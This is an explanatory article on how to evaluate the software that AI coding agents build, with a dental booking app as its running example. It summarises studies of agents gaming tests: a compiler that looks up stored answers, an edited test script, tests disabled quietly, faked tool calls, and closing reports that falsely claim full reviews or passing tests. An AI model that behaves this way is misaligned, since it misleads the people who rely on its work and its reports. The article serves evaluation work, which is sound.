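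Evaluators also cannot foresee everything that an agent will get wrong. On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues compared tests written before anyone had seen the agents' work with audits of each run. The advance tests caught only 13.4 per cent of the faulty runs that the individual audits caught. When the auditing system examined up to three runs per task and reused the resulting tests on all the others, it caught 72.4 per cent. But only about half of this method's rejections matched the individual audits, mainly because the task descriptions were unclear. For a single dental app, it makes sense to write most tests in advance and add some after looking at what the agent built. A researcher comparing ten agents should check a new test against the original request before applying it to all ten.

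### SpecBench

An agent works better when it can run some tests, because it can find and correct its own mistakes. But it may produce software that passes those tests and does little else. The usual precaution is to show the agent some tests and hide others.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) used this arrangement to measure how far visible tests can mislead. Its 30 programming tasks range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and visible tests, most of which exercise one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine the same features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test asks for all three in one query. The benchmark has 1,779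 visible tests and 2,783 held-out tests, and each task has a reference program that passes all of that task's tests.

The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and the open-source tool OpenCode with several other models. An outer program repeatedly asked the agent to improve its work and used one of three strategies to choose which version to continue from. Visible pass rates were close to 100 per cent for almost every combination, but held-out pass rates varied widely. With Claude Code, the average gap between the two was 43 to 48 points under all three strategies.

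Larger tasks tended to have larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program (the abstract gives 28). The worst gap was 21 points among tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those of over 25,000. But program length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it can't reliably predict the gap for a particular project. The tasks are also programs like compilers and emulators, whose parts depend on one another more closely than the pages of a booking app do.

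Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them. Giving the agents more rounds of improvement didn't reliably shrink them. In several settings the worst gaps grew, since an agent can keep adding fixes for individual tests without improving the underlying design.

Zhao and colleagues tried showing the agent tests of the combinations as well, while keeping the held-out tests the same. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. The extra tests seem to help an agent that could have built the combination but had no signal that it was missing.

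These four programs show how different the causes of a gap can be:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that looks up stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Earlier, genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| Claude's C Compiler, built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |

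The first compiler uses a 2,900-line table of stored results instead of compiling anything. Codex produced the table by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. The outer program then selected this version over the genuine compiler because it passed more visible tests. In the database, each feature works alone, but the code for grouping rows cannot find a column that came from joining two tables.

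Claude's C Compiler is a separate project of 186,000 lines, and its developers never used SpecBench's tests. They had tested it on more than 900 valid C programs, and it handles valid programs well. Most of its failures on the held-out tests occur because it also accepts invalid programs, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. A booking app can easily have the same weakness if all its tests use sensible inputs. The evaluator should also try to book a time in the past, a Sunday when the practice is closed, and an appointment without a patient's name.

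### Does a gap show that the agent cheated?

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is supposed to stand for. One objection is that combinations of features are harder to get right than single features, so an honest programmer's ordinary bugs would also produce a gap.

Some arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose that each feature of a program works on 95 per cent of realistic inputs, and that the visible tests happen to use only inputs that work, so the visible pass rate is 100 per cent. If features fail independently, a held-out test that uses four of them passes with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. This produces a gap of about 19 points between the visible and held-out pass rates without any cheating.

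Zhao and colleagues reply that the held-out tests add no new requirements. The specification already requires the combinations and tells the agent that people will use the finished system this way, so a program that met the specification would pass both sets. This is a good answer to the objection that the held-out tests are unfair. Failing them shows that the software is unfinished, but not why the agent left it that way.

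The paper's evidence favours ordinary failures in most cases. In a sample of the programs read for the paper, deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare, and features that didn't work together and unhandled special cases were much more common. The paper also says that the database was not a deliberate hack. Claude's C Compiler has a gap even though nobody had optimised it for the visible tests. However, the database gap shrank by 26 points once the agent could see combined queries, which suggests that the agent had stopped at what the visible tests checked. That is still a kind of fitting to the tests, even without an intention to deceive. A more direct experiment would be to give the same agent the specification with no visible tests and see whether its held-out score improved.

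*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) examined why solutions pass visible tests but fail held-out ones. It gave three coding agents difficult programming-contest problems and held out a random 30 per cent of each problem's tests, up to ten. The held-out tests were no harder than the visible ones. On the 145 problems with clear descriptions, nine solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Four were honest attempts that missed a special case or ran too slowly, three used shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and two contained stored answers. Each of the four honest attempts failed just one held-out test. Three other shortcut solutions passed every test, including the held-out ones, so passing held-out tests does not prove that a solution is honest.

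An evaluator can more easily identify why software passes the visible tests but fails held-out ones by including two kinds of held-out test. Some repeat a visible test with different names, dates and times, and others combine features. Software that contains stored answers should fail both kinds, whereas software whose features don't work together should fail mainly the combinations. The evaluator still has to read the code to be sure.

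### The dental app's results

The evaluator gives the agent 30 visible tests and keeps 40 held-out tests on a machine that the agent cannot reach. The evaluator also keeps a clean copy of the visible tests for the final run, because an agent can edit the copy in its own workspace. One agent in EvilGenie changed its testing script, although its solution was correct.

The finished app passes 30 of 30 visible tests and 34 of 40 held-out tests, so

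gap = 30/30 − 34/40 = 100% − 85% = 15 percentage points.

Four of the six failures concern double booking. In the visible test, two patients try to book the same dentist at 10:00, and the app correctly refuses the second. The four held-out tests use appointments that start at different times. For example, one patient books a root canal from 10:00 to 11:30 and another asks for a check-up from 10:30 to 11:00. The app saves both, although they overlap. It seems to compare only the starting times.

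The other two failures concern rescheduling. In one test, a patient moves a check-up to later the same day, and in the other, to a different day. The new time appears correctly on the schedule in both tests, but no one else can book the old time.

The evaluator repeats all six by hand before concluding that the app is at fault. For instance, if a test had accidentally booked the second patient with a different dentist, the app would have been right to accept the booking. The failures are genuine, so the app does not meet must-have 3 (overlapping bookings) or must-have 5 (freeing the old time).

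The 15-point gap depends partly on how many tests the evaluator happened to write for each fault. With one test of overlapping appointments instead of four, the app would have passed 34 of 37, a gap of 8 points. With ten, it would have passed 34 of 46, a gap of 26 points, even though the app is equally faulty in every case. The gap is useful for comparing agents that face the same tests, but the practice will learn more from seeing which two criteria failed.

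### Why a held-out test works only once

Suppose the evaluator sends the six failed tests to the agent, and the agent returns an app that passes all 40. The app may now compare appointments properly, or it may only have a special rule for root canals, so that a 60-minute crown fitting still overlaps with the next appointment. Passing the six tests no longer shows which is true, because the agent used them to write the new code. Wu and colleagues say that such a test can stay in the collection to show if the fault returns, but that it no longer counts as unseen evidence.

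In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of feedback on 449 real programming problems. A model wrote a fix, and a separate tool used the same model to write a test. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the fixes passed their tests at the first attempt, but 50 of these failed the benchmark's hidden tests. The model then had up to 15 rounds to revise the fixes or the tests in the remaining 220 cases. This produced 22 more passes, 14 of which failed the hidden tests. The failure rate surely rose partly because these problems were harder, and some of the model's tests were probably wrong. Newer models may also do better. Still, a pass after feedback was much weaker evidence of a correct fix than a pass without it.

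Giving the agent less information about a test doesn't fully solve the problem. When Ahmed and colleagues hid the test and told the model only whether its fix had passed, 8 of the 14 fixes that eventually passed still failed a separate set of hidden tests.

Statisticians face the same problem when they reuse held-out data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows why even short answers about held-out data make it less reliable for evaluation. Suppose the agent receives *k* yes-or-no answers about the held-out tests. There are 2ᵏ possible sets of answers, so the agent could deliver at most 2ᵏ different apps. If each app has a probability of at most β of getting a misleadingly good score, the probability that at least one of them does is at most 2ᵏβ.

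Hoeffding's inequality gives a rough idea of the size of the effect if the 40 tests are treated as an independent random sample of what patients and staff will do. For an app built without any feedback, the probability that the pass rate exceeds the true success rate by 20 points or more is at most *e*^(−3.2), or about 4 per cent. After one yes-or-no answer, the limit rises to about 8 per cent. After five answers it is above 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing, and a full list of results contains 40 answers. This is a worst case, and seeing the tests does no harm if the agent repairs the underlying fault. An evaluator's hand-picked tests aren't a random sample either, so the numbers only illustrate how quickly feedback weakens the guarantee.

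Choosing between apps has a similar effect, even if no agent sees a result. If the practice pays for five builds and keeps the one with the highest held-out score, that score will tend to be too high, because the winner probably benefited from luck.

The evaluator should describe the fault to the agent but withhold the test. "The app accepts appointments that overlap when they start at different times" is enough detail for a competent repair. From then on, the six tests count as visible. The evaluator writes new held-out tests for the same two criteria, with other treatments, dentists and times, and reruns the 34 tests that passed in case the repair has broken something else.

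## Checking the agent's report of what it did

In its closing report, the agent called the dental app complete, but the app failed six held-out tests. An evaluator will probably start with the report because it is shorter than the log. It is useful as a list of things to check, and an admission such as "I could not test the reminder emails" shows where to look first. But the model that got double booking wrong also wrote the report, so the same mistake can appear in both the app and the report.

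An agent's general claim of success is almost no evidence that its work is correct. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, sampled 600 submissions that five agents had presented as finished, half of which had failed hidden tests. The agents claimed success in 79.3 per cent of the failed submissions and 69.7 per cent of the successful ones. One model, Claude Fable 5, accounts for much of the difference, so a success claim isn't necessarily a sign of failure.

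### Splitting the report into claims

The evaluator can check the report by splitting it into separate claims and looking for the command, output or file that would support each one. If the agent says it did something, the log should contain the command. If it says something works, the log should contain a test of it run after the last change to the relevant code. If it says it left some files alone, the evaluator can compare them with the originals. If it names a library, the evaluator can search the code to see whether the app uses it.

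The evaluator then marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unchecked. If a complete log contains no browser session, it contradicts the claim that the agent looked at the pages in a browser. But if the log contains no timing of the schedule page, the claim that the page is fast is only unchecked, because the page may still be fast.

For the dental app, the result might look like this:

| Claim in the closing report | What the evaluator finds | Mark |
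|---|---|---|
| "All 30 tests pass." | The last test run shows 30 passes, and the agent changed nothing afterwards. | Supported |
| "I did not change the test files." | The files match the evaluator's clean copy. | Supported |
| "The app prevents double booking." | The app saves overlapping appointments that start at different times. | Contradicted |
| "I checked every page on a phone-sized screen." | The agent never opened a browser. | Contradicted |
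| "The schedule stays fast with a full year of bookings." | Nobody has tried it. | Unchecked |

Only the claim about the phone-sized screen is overclaiming, because the agent's log shows that it did not do what it claimed. This is a reason to distrust whatever else the agent says it checked. The claim about double booking is an ordinary mistake, because the agent saw the app refuse a second booking at 10:00 and never tried 10:30. An unchecked claim is not evidence either way, so if a must-have requirement depends on one, the evaluator has to test it.

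*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) gives examples from real developers' sessions. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files for text without running the tests. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but it had only compared files and checked their status. Some reports contained figures that nobody could confirm, such as "added 62 new tests" when the log showed a handful of edits.

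### How much the report leaves out

Checking every claim in the agent's report won't reveal anything the agent didn't mention. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 sessions and found that closing reports mentioned an average of 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions.

This mostly reflects how long the logs are compared with the reports. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, and the method matches each claim to at most one action. Four claims can therefore cover at most 4/59 of such a log, or about 7 per cent, even if one of them is "I edited twelve files". Length also affects a second measure, in which a model tried to reconstruct the types of action in each log from the report alone. It averaged 0.20 out of 1 on a score that combines precision and recall, as Ask-F1 does. Naming four of 59 actions, all correctly, would score only 0.13.

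A thin report is not much of a warning sign, either. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions. It is more useful to look closely at the places where the agent departed from its stated plan. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log (correlation 0.55). The comparison uses only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it can't show that a report describes work the agent abandoned.

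Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were unsupported, but their method failed. A model compared the claims with the logs and found no support for 35.3 per cent of them. To test the model, the researchers judged 99 claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. Their judgements matched the model's on only 56 per cent of these claims, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The model found support for 67 per cent of these claims, while the researchers found support for 36 per cent.

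We therefore can't tell from the study how often closing reports are false. The study suggests that 35.3 per cent is a lower bound, since the model was too lenient, but draws no conclusions from it. The hand-coded figure can't replace it, because the 99 claims were balanced across the model's verdicts rather than sampled at random. An evaluator who lets a model mark the claims should check some of its marks by hand, especially the "supported" ones.

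*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for omissions more directly, with 4,799 questions about what had happened during 37 coding tasks, such as which test scripts the agent created and what each one did. A model answered 52.0 per cent correctly from the agents' reports and 92.7 per cent from the full record. In 30 tasks where the agent's repair had passed hidden tests, the difference at the end of the task was still 34.8 percentage points. In one task, the agent discovered that changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other device, but never mentioned this in its progress reports.

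The questions came from facts that a model picked from the record, and a client would not care about all of them. But the gap was about as large, at 36.1 points, for questions that two models both considered relevant to a supervisor. Two human annotators also found that more than half of the missing information was about things the reports mentioned in too little detail.

An easy remedy is to question the agent directly. When Xu and colleagues asked the agents the questions directly, the agents answered 93.6 per cent correctly. The evaluator of the dental app can ask the agent what it tried that didn't work, which criteria it never tested, and what it would check next. The answers also need checking, but they may point to problems the evaluator would not have thought to look for.

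### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured false reports with a benchmark called OverclaimBench, which tests agents on reviewing files, not on building software. Its five scenarios are planning a software team's work from a backlog, vetting a set of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. The prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped its review.

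Twelve agents attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the scenarios, which left 1,140 runs. All the files in a scenario fit into each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so lack of room can't explain why an agent skipped some. A file counted as read if a single line unique to it appeared in any tool's output, which is a lenient standard. A judge model then compared the list of unread files with the agent's report.

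Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files:

| What happened in the run | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| It skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| It skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| It skipped files and claimed a full review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

The agent left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs, it misled the user, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the unread files. That share ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. Overclaiming, which here means making an explicit false claim, occurred in 52.8 per cent of incomplete runs overall.

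Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything. They missed the defects mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. The false claim itself was not the cause, since agents that admitted skipping files missed even more, though many of those admissions came from the proof scenario, where the defects were harder to find. The false claim causes harm later, because a client who believes it has no reason to check the work again.

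These rates should not be applied to ordinary programming. Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2 per cent of them. The figures are compatible because the 2 per cent covers only severe cases among all sessions, while Smyth and colleagues counted any misleading report of a long review that the agent left incomplete.

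The log must also be complete and genuine to serve as evidence. Some agents delegate work to subagents, and Smyth and colleagues had to add the subagents' records before they could tell which files any agent had read. When the researchers required delegation, agents read more files, but still didn't disclose the gap in 83 to 100 per cent of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues also cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, into an incident in which agents expected a scorer to inspect their logs. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 logs showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. The evaluator should therefore keep the log where the agent can't write to it.

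### When the agent's own tests gave a warning

OverclaimBench measures whether an agent did the work it reported. Cuadron and Gupta studied agents that did the work, tested it and were still wrong. Their benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent handles each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code as it stood after the previous request. Hidden tests check every submission, but the agent never sees the results. On average, the ten agents in the study finished 51 per cent of the chains with every test passing.

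The agents ran tests before 97 per cent of their submissions, and 59 per cent of the failed submissions followed a clean test run. In those cases the agent could truthfully say that its tests passed, even though the software was wrong. In one example, Claude Fable 5 only had to add a function for lists, but it saw two old tests failing and changed a neighbouring function to make them pass. It then reported "All 87 tests pass". The two old tests were out of date, and the change broke behaviour that earlier requests in the chain had specified.

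In other cases, the log already showed that a test was failing. Cuadron and Gupta examined 300 failed submissions from earlier runs of five models. At least 43 failed a hidden test that appeared by name in the agent's own test output, where its last recorded result was a failure. The true number may be higher, because agents often print only a summary of their test results. An evaluator can check for this quickly by listing every test that failed in the log and finding its last result.

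It is best to check the agent's report before asking for another feature. In a separate experiment with five models, 22 to 30 per cent of requests failed when they followed an undetected mistake, compared with 4 to 17 per cent when they followed verified work. This was partly because later requests were harder. But in the three models for which the comparison was made, the same requests failed less often, by 9 to 19 percentage points, when the agent started from the developers' own code.

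Telling an agent only that its work had failed, and giving it one chance to repair after each failure, raised the average share of finished chains from 51 to 59 per cent. Asking another agent to judge the work worked badly. When Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review finished code, seven accepted 77 to 95 per cent of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected 41 to 58 per cent of the correct ones.

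### Why agents stop early or overstate their work

A mismatch between the report and the log shows that a claim is false, but not that the agent meant to deceive. Smyth and colleagues deliberately define overclaiming without reference to intent, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that an agent may well have "believed" it had reached the state it described.

One explanation is that training rewards reports that look successful. A grader that sees only the final answer may score a confident claim of completion higher than an honest account of what is missing. OpenAI provided some direct support for this when it attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. This does not seem to have solved the problem, since the later GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench still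 claimed a full review in 48.4 per cent of their incomplete runs.

The training tasks may also have been too easy to teach the model the difference between doing the work and reporting that it is done. If a model nearly always finishes its work during training, both earn the same reward. The two behaviors differ only when a task is so long or tedious that finishing it takes much more effort than claiming to have finished. Smyth and colleagues also cite research in which training on short tasks led agents to stop early, even with time left. These explanations are plausible, but they did not test whether any of these pressures caused the overclaiming they measured.

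An agent's written reasoning can be better evidence of intent than a mismatch between its report and what it did. In some of the real sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly did so, which is hard to explain as forgetfulness. The agent's intent makes little difference to the dental practice, because disabling a test by mistake leaves the same code untested.

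### What the developers measure

AI companies now check for some of this before they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated audit in which Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to falsely claim it had completed a task. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to lie.

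According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 listed "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours. The safety overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That figure combines many kinds of misbehaviour, so false claims of completion may have fallen by more or less than half.

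A good result on a developer's test may not carry over to other work. The agency Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Fable 5, puts the model's rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6 per cent, down from 65.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 left files unread in 53 of its 100 runs and falsely claimed a full review in 39 of those 53.

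## Using the software: browser testing and playtesting

The agent that built the dental app reported that it had checked every page on a phone-sized screen, but its log contains no browser session. The evaluator therefore has to open the app on a phone, and may find a fault that the held-out tests missed. For example, the calendar might cover the "Book" button on a small screen, which would stop patients from booking on their phones even though a test script running in a desktop-sized window could still press the button.

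In *GameXpert-Bench*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 15 AI models each build the same 97 browser games, then checked whether particular events happened, such as two tiles merging into one. In 5.3 per cent of about 43,000 checks, the feature looked complete in the code but failed, or only partly worked, when the game ran. More than half of these failures happened because the game crashed or didn't load. In most of the others, the game moved into the wrong state or gave the player no clear response. The rate was 0.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 17.3 per cent for Seed-2.1-pro, so how far an evaluator can trust code that looks complete depends heavily on which model wrote it.

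In another part of the study, a model called MiniMax-M3 redesigned the screens of an existing game but left out the tag that marks where the styling instructions end, so the browser showed only a blank screen. The new design was all in the code, and a reviewer could easily overlook one missing tag, but anyone who opened the game would notice the problem at once.

### Four ways to operate the software

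A person can notice problems that nobody thought to list, such as a calendar that starts the week on the wrong day. But Krishnan (2025), in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*, explains that Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, decided against human testers for its benchmark of web apps because they would have cost too much and taken too long. Human testers also sometimes gave up looking for a feature that was there, while the company's testing agent kept looking and found it. And a person working alone can't easily press "Book" on two computers at the same instant.

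A fixed script can do that, and it can repeat a thousand bookings overnight, but whoever writes it has to know where the buttons are or what they are called. This is manageable for one dental app, because the evaluator can look at the finished page and adjust the script. It is much harder for a researcher with hundreds of apps that all look different. Vals AI could have told the agents exactly how to structure their apps, but Krishnan points out that the requests would then no longer have resembled those of real users. A script also detects only the problems it was written to check for. It can confirm that a booking reaches the schedule without detecting that the patient's name is printed on top of the time.

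A recording stores mouse movements, clicks and key presses with their timing, so a program can replay them later. It is easy to make and lets several evaluators watch the same events. But the replay can't adjust to what the app does, so if an unexpected message appears, it keeps clicking where the button used to be. For the same reason, a recording made with one dental app is useless for testing another, and it may fail even on the same app if something appears in a random place or loads more slowly.

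An AI agent can test an app by looking at the screen and deciding what to do next, so it can handle a layout it has never seen. In late 2025, this kind of testing cost Vals AI 10 to 20 dollars per app, often more than building the app had cost. An agent may also take a different route each time, stop too early, or get stuck where a person would not. Researchers can reduce these problems by telling the agent exactly which tasks to complete and letting it work out the steps.

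### Vibe Code Bench

*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach with 100 descriptions of web apps, such as a habit tracker and a service for reserving parking spaces. Each app has between 6 and 23 workflows, for a total of 964 workflows and 10,131 steps. In a workflow for a social network, for instance, the tester creates an account, publishes a post, comments on it and signs out.

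The testing agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, opens a new browser session for each workflow, tries each step and marks it as passed or failed. A workflow passes if at least 90 per cent of its steps do, and the app's score is the percentage of workflows that pass. An app that doesn't start scores zero. The best of the 16 models in the study, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 61.8 per cent.

To check the testing agent, Tran and colleagues gave 18 of the apps to three human testers, who tried the same steps without knowing which model had built which app. The agent agreed with the testers on 86.4 per cent of steps on average, slightly less often than any two testers agreed with each other (88.6 to 93.6 per cent).

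Agreement with the human testers depended on the model. When GPT-5.2 controlled the browser, agreement was only 36.1 per cent, worse than tossing a coin, even though GPT-5.2 was one of the best models at building the apps. An evaluator who wants to use an agent as a tester should therefore first try it on a few dozen steps that people have already marked, even if the agent is a good programmer.

The 90 per cent threshold allows for minor faults in the app. Krishnan adds that Vals AI chose the figure because of how often human testers agreed with one another. Some tolerance is reasonable because small error rates add up over many steps. If the tester wrongly fails 2 per cent of working steps at random, a flawless ten-step workflow has an 18 per cent chance of at least one failed step but only a 1.6 per cent chance of two or more, so tolerating one failure avoids most false rejections.

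The threshold wrongly treats all steps as equally important. In a 20-step workflow for the dental app, for example, a patient might register, choose a treatment, dentist and time, and enter a phone number, but the app might fail to save the appointment. If the other 19 steps pass, the workflow scores 95 per cent and passes, even though the practice has no record of the appointment.

The tolerance also depends on how finely someone happened to divide the workflow. A nine-step workflow must pass every step, while a ten-step workflow can fail one and a 20-step workflow can fail two. For a single app, it's better to mark the steps that correspond to must-haves, require all of them to pass, and repeat any failed step by hand in case the mistake was the tester's.

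The study also gives agents a reason to use their own software before handing it over. Across the 16 models, those that used a browser more while building tended to score higher (correlation 0.72). The testing may not have caused the better results, since a more capable model may both test more and write better code. But the correlation is another reason to be wary of a log without a browser session.

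### When the screen and the data disagree

A browser agent sees what a user sees, which may differ from what the app has stored. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) tested both what the app displayed and what it stored. Eight models built versions of 12 business products from written specifications, including Calendly, a meeting scheduler, and HubSpot, a customer and sales tracker. Each model built each product three times, for a total of 288 builds.

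Every build went through 39 to 187 hidden tests of its underlying functions, and an agent tried to complete typical tasks with it in a browser. To validate both methods, experts supplied a correct version of each product, which had to score 100 per cent on both in three separate runs.

Seven of the eight models scored lower in the browser than on the hidden tests. The average difference was 7.6 percentage points according to the report, although its figures for the individual models give 8.6. The difference was far larger for some products. GPT-5.5's versions of HubSpot passed about 85 per cent of the hidden tests but only about 14 per cent of the browser criteria, because users could not reach much of what the model had built. The browser agent may have missed a few things that a patient person would have found, but it did not have this problem with the experts' version.

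GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes had the opposite problem. A task appeared to succeed on the screen, but the hidden tests showed that the app had stored the change incorrectly or not at all. In the dental app, the first kind of fault would be a working function for moving appointments that has no button. The second would be the app confirming a booking that it hadn't saved. Acceptance tests that start on the patient's page and end at the staff schedule catch both faults.

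Even a careful person or a browser agent, working alone, is likely to miss faults that need two users. In 16 of the 24 versions of Calendly, two people could book the same time. The ordinary double-booking test can miss this fault because the second patient tries to book only after the first has finished. If two patients press "Book" within a few milliseconds of each other, the app may check the slot for the second patient before it has saved the first patient's booking. It then finds the slot free both times and saves both bookings. In the same way, 22 of the 24 versions of the online shop Shopify sold the last item in stock twice.

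The evaluator can test the dental app for this with a script that sends two bookings for the same slot at once and checks that the app saves exactly one. The script should repeat the test perhaps a hundred times, because the fault depends on timing and may appear only occasionally. Chauhan and colleagues recommend going further by simulating groups of users who compete for the same slots and stock, and who edit the same records.

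### GameCraft-Bench

Games take longer to test than booking apps, since somebody has to reach the last level to find out whether it works. *GameCraft-Bench* avoids this problem by having the agent that builds a game also demonstrate it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GameCraft-Bench*, wrote 140 tasks for Godot, a free program for making and running games. They range from platform games and puzzles to visual novels. Each task goes through five steps:

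1. The agent receives a description of the game, but not the rubric by which a judge will grade it. One description asks for a dark-fantasy battle game in which a small squad faces a larger enemy force.
2. The agent builds the game and supplies one to ten recordings of mouse and keyboard input, each lasting up to 20 seconds.
3. The evaluation program tries to launch the game. If the game doesn't start, or none of the recordings is readable, the score is zero.
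4. The program replays each recording in a fresh copy of the game and films the screen.
5. GPT-5.5 looks at two frames per second of the film and scores each item in the rubric from 0 to 1. If the game has to show something only once, such as a victory screen, its best recording counts. For qualities that should be present throughout, such as readable text, the score is the average over the recordings.

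The rubric has four categories: core mechanics (M), depth of content (D), functional visuals (V), which include readable text and clear feedback, and art and presentation (A). The final score is

Score = B × (0.15M + 0.35D + 0.15V + 0.35A),

where B is 1 if the game passes the launch check and 0 if it doesn't. A game that launches and scores 0.8 for mechanics, 0.4 for depth, 0.6 for visuals and 0.3 for art receives

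0.15 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.12 + 0.14 + 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.455.

With equal weights, it would have scored 0.525. Luo and colleagues gave depth and art more weight to reward complete games over prototypes with one working mechanic. This is reasonable, but it means good artwork can make up for broken rules. In principle, a game with no working mechanics could still score 0.85, so the score ranks games but doesn't show which are finished.

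The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, averaged 41.46 per cent. It did best on mechanics, at 55 per cent, and worst on art, at 37 per cent. More recent models would probably do better.

### Should the builder choose what the evaluator sees?

An agent that supplies its own recordings can leave out whatever doesn't work, even without intending to deceive, because it will naturally demonstrate the parts it has finished. The format makes this easier by allowing a recording to start from a "scenario", a situation that the agent has programmed the game to load directly. Scenarios are a sensible way to show a late level within 20 seconds, but a game could load its final battle from one even if no player could reach that battle from the title screen. Where only the best recording counts, the agent also needs just one that succeeds.

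Luo and colleagues chose this arrangement, despite its drawback, so that every judge sees the same play. Without recordings, the evaluation program would have to work out how to play each game before judging it, and a poor score might mean either that the game was bad or that the program played it badly.

The arrangement can also make a game look worse than it is. Five games by the model MiMo-V2.5-Pro launched properly but scored zero because the agent had supplied no recordings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged only 2.15 per cent, partly because it often didn't follow the recording instructions. On a different benchmark that needed no recordings, the same model built a usable browser game in 62 per cent of tasks. The two sets of games differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the 2.15 per cent is clearly a poor measure of whether DeepSeek's games work.

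This drawback may be acceptable to a researcher who compares agents under the same rules, but a client deciding whether to accept one piece of software has less reason to tolerate it. If the agent supplies a recording of a patient booking an appointment, the evaluator can watch it to learn how the app works, then start from the front page and book a different appointment.

### Agents that explore

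The benchmark in which DeepSeek did better is *WebGameBench* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Here the evaluator, an agent running on GPT-5.4, does have to work out how to play. It reads the description of the game, opens the game in a browser and tests it for up to two hours, deciding for itself what to try. It then labels the game excellent, usable or unusable. A usable game can be played through its main course but has minor defects.

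People also played 43 of the games. At its highest reasoning setting, the agent agreed with them 85.0 per cent of the time on whether a game was usable at all, compared with 66.7 per cent at the medium setting. It agreed on the exact label only 50.0 per cent of the time, mainly because it labelled 12 games usable that people had labelled excellent.

The best builder, Claude Opus 4.7, produced a usable game in 76.9 per cent of tasks and an excellent one in 20.2 per cent. The figure for usable games is fairly trustworthy, but the one for excellent games may be too low, although the testing agent may have found defects that the human players overlooked. You and colleagues recommend human review to distinguish usable games from excellent ones.

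An exploring agent also has to play well enough to reach the parts of the game it is testing. *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with three people on about 120 levels from 20 browser games. The best model cleared 82 per cent of the levels and the people cleared 92 per cent, with up to 20 attempts at each level. A tester that can't get past level six can't check whether level seven works, and it may not be able to distinguish a broken level six from a difficult one.

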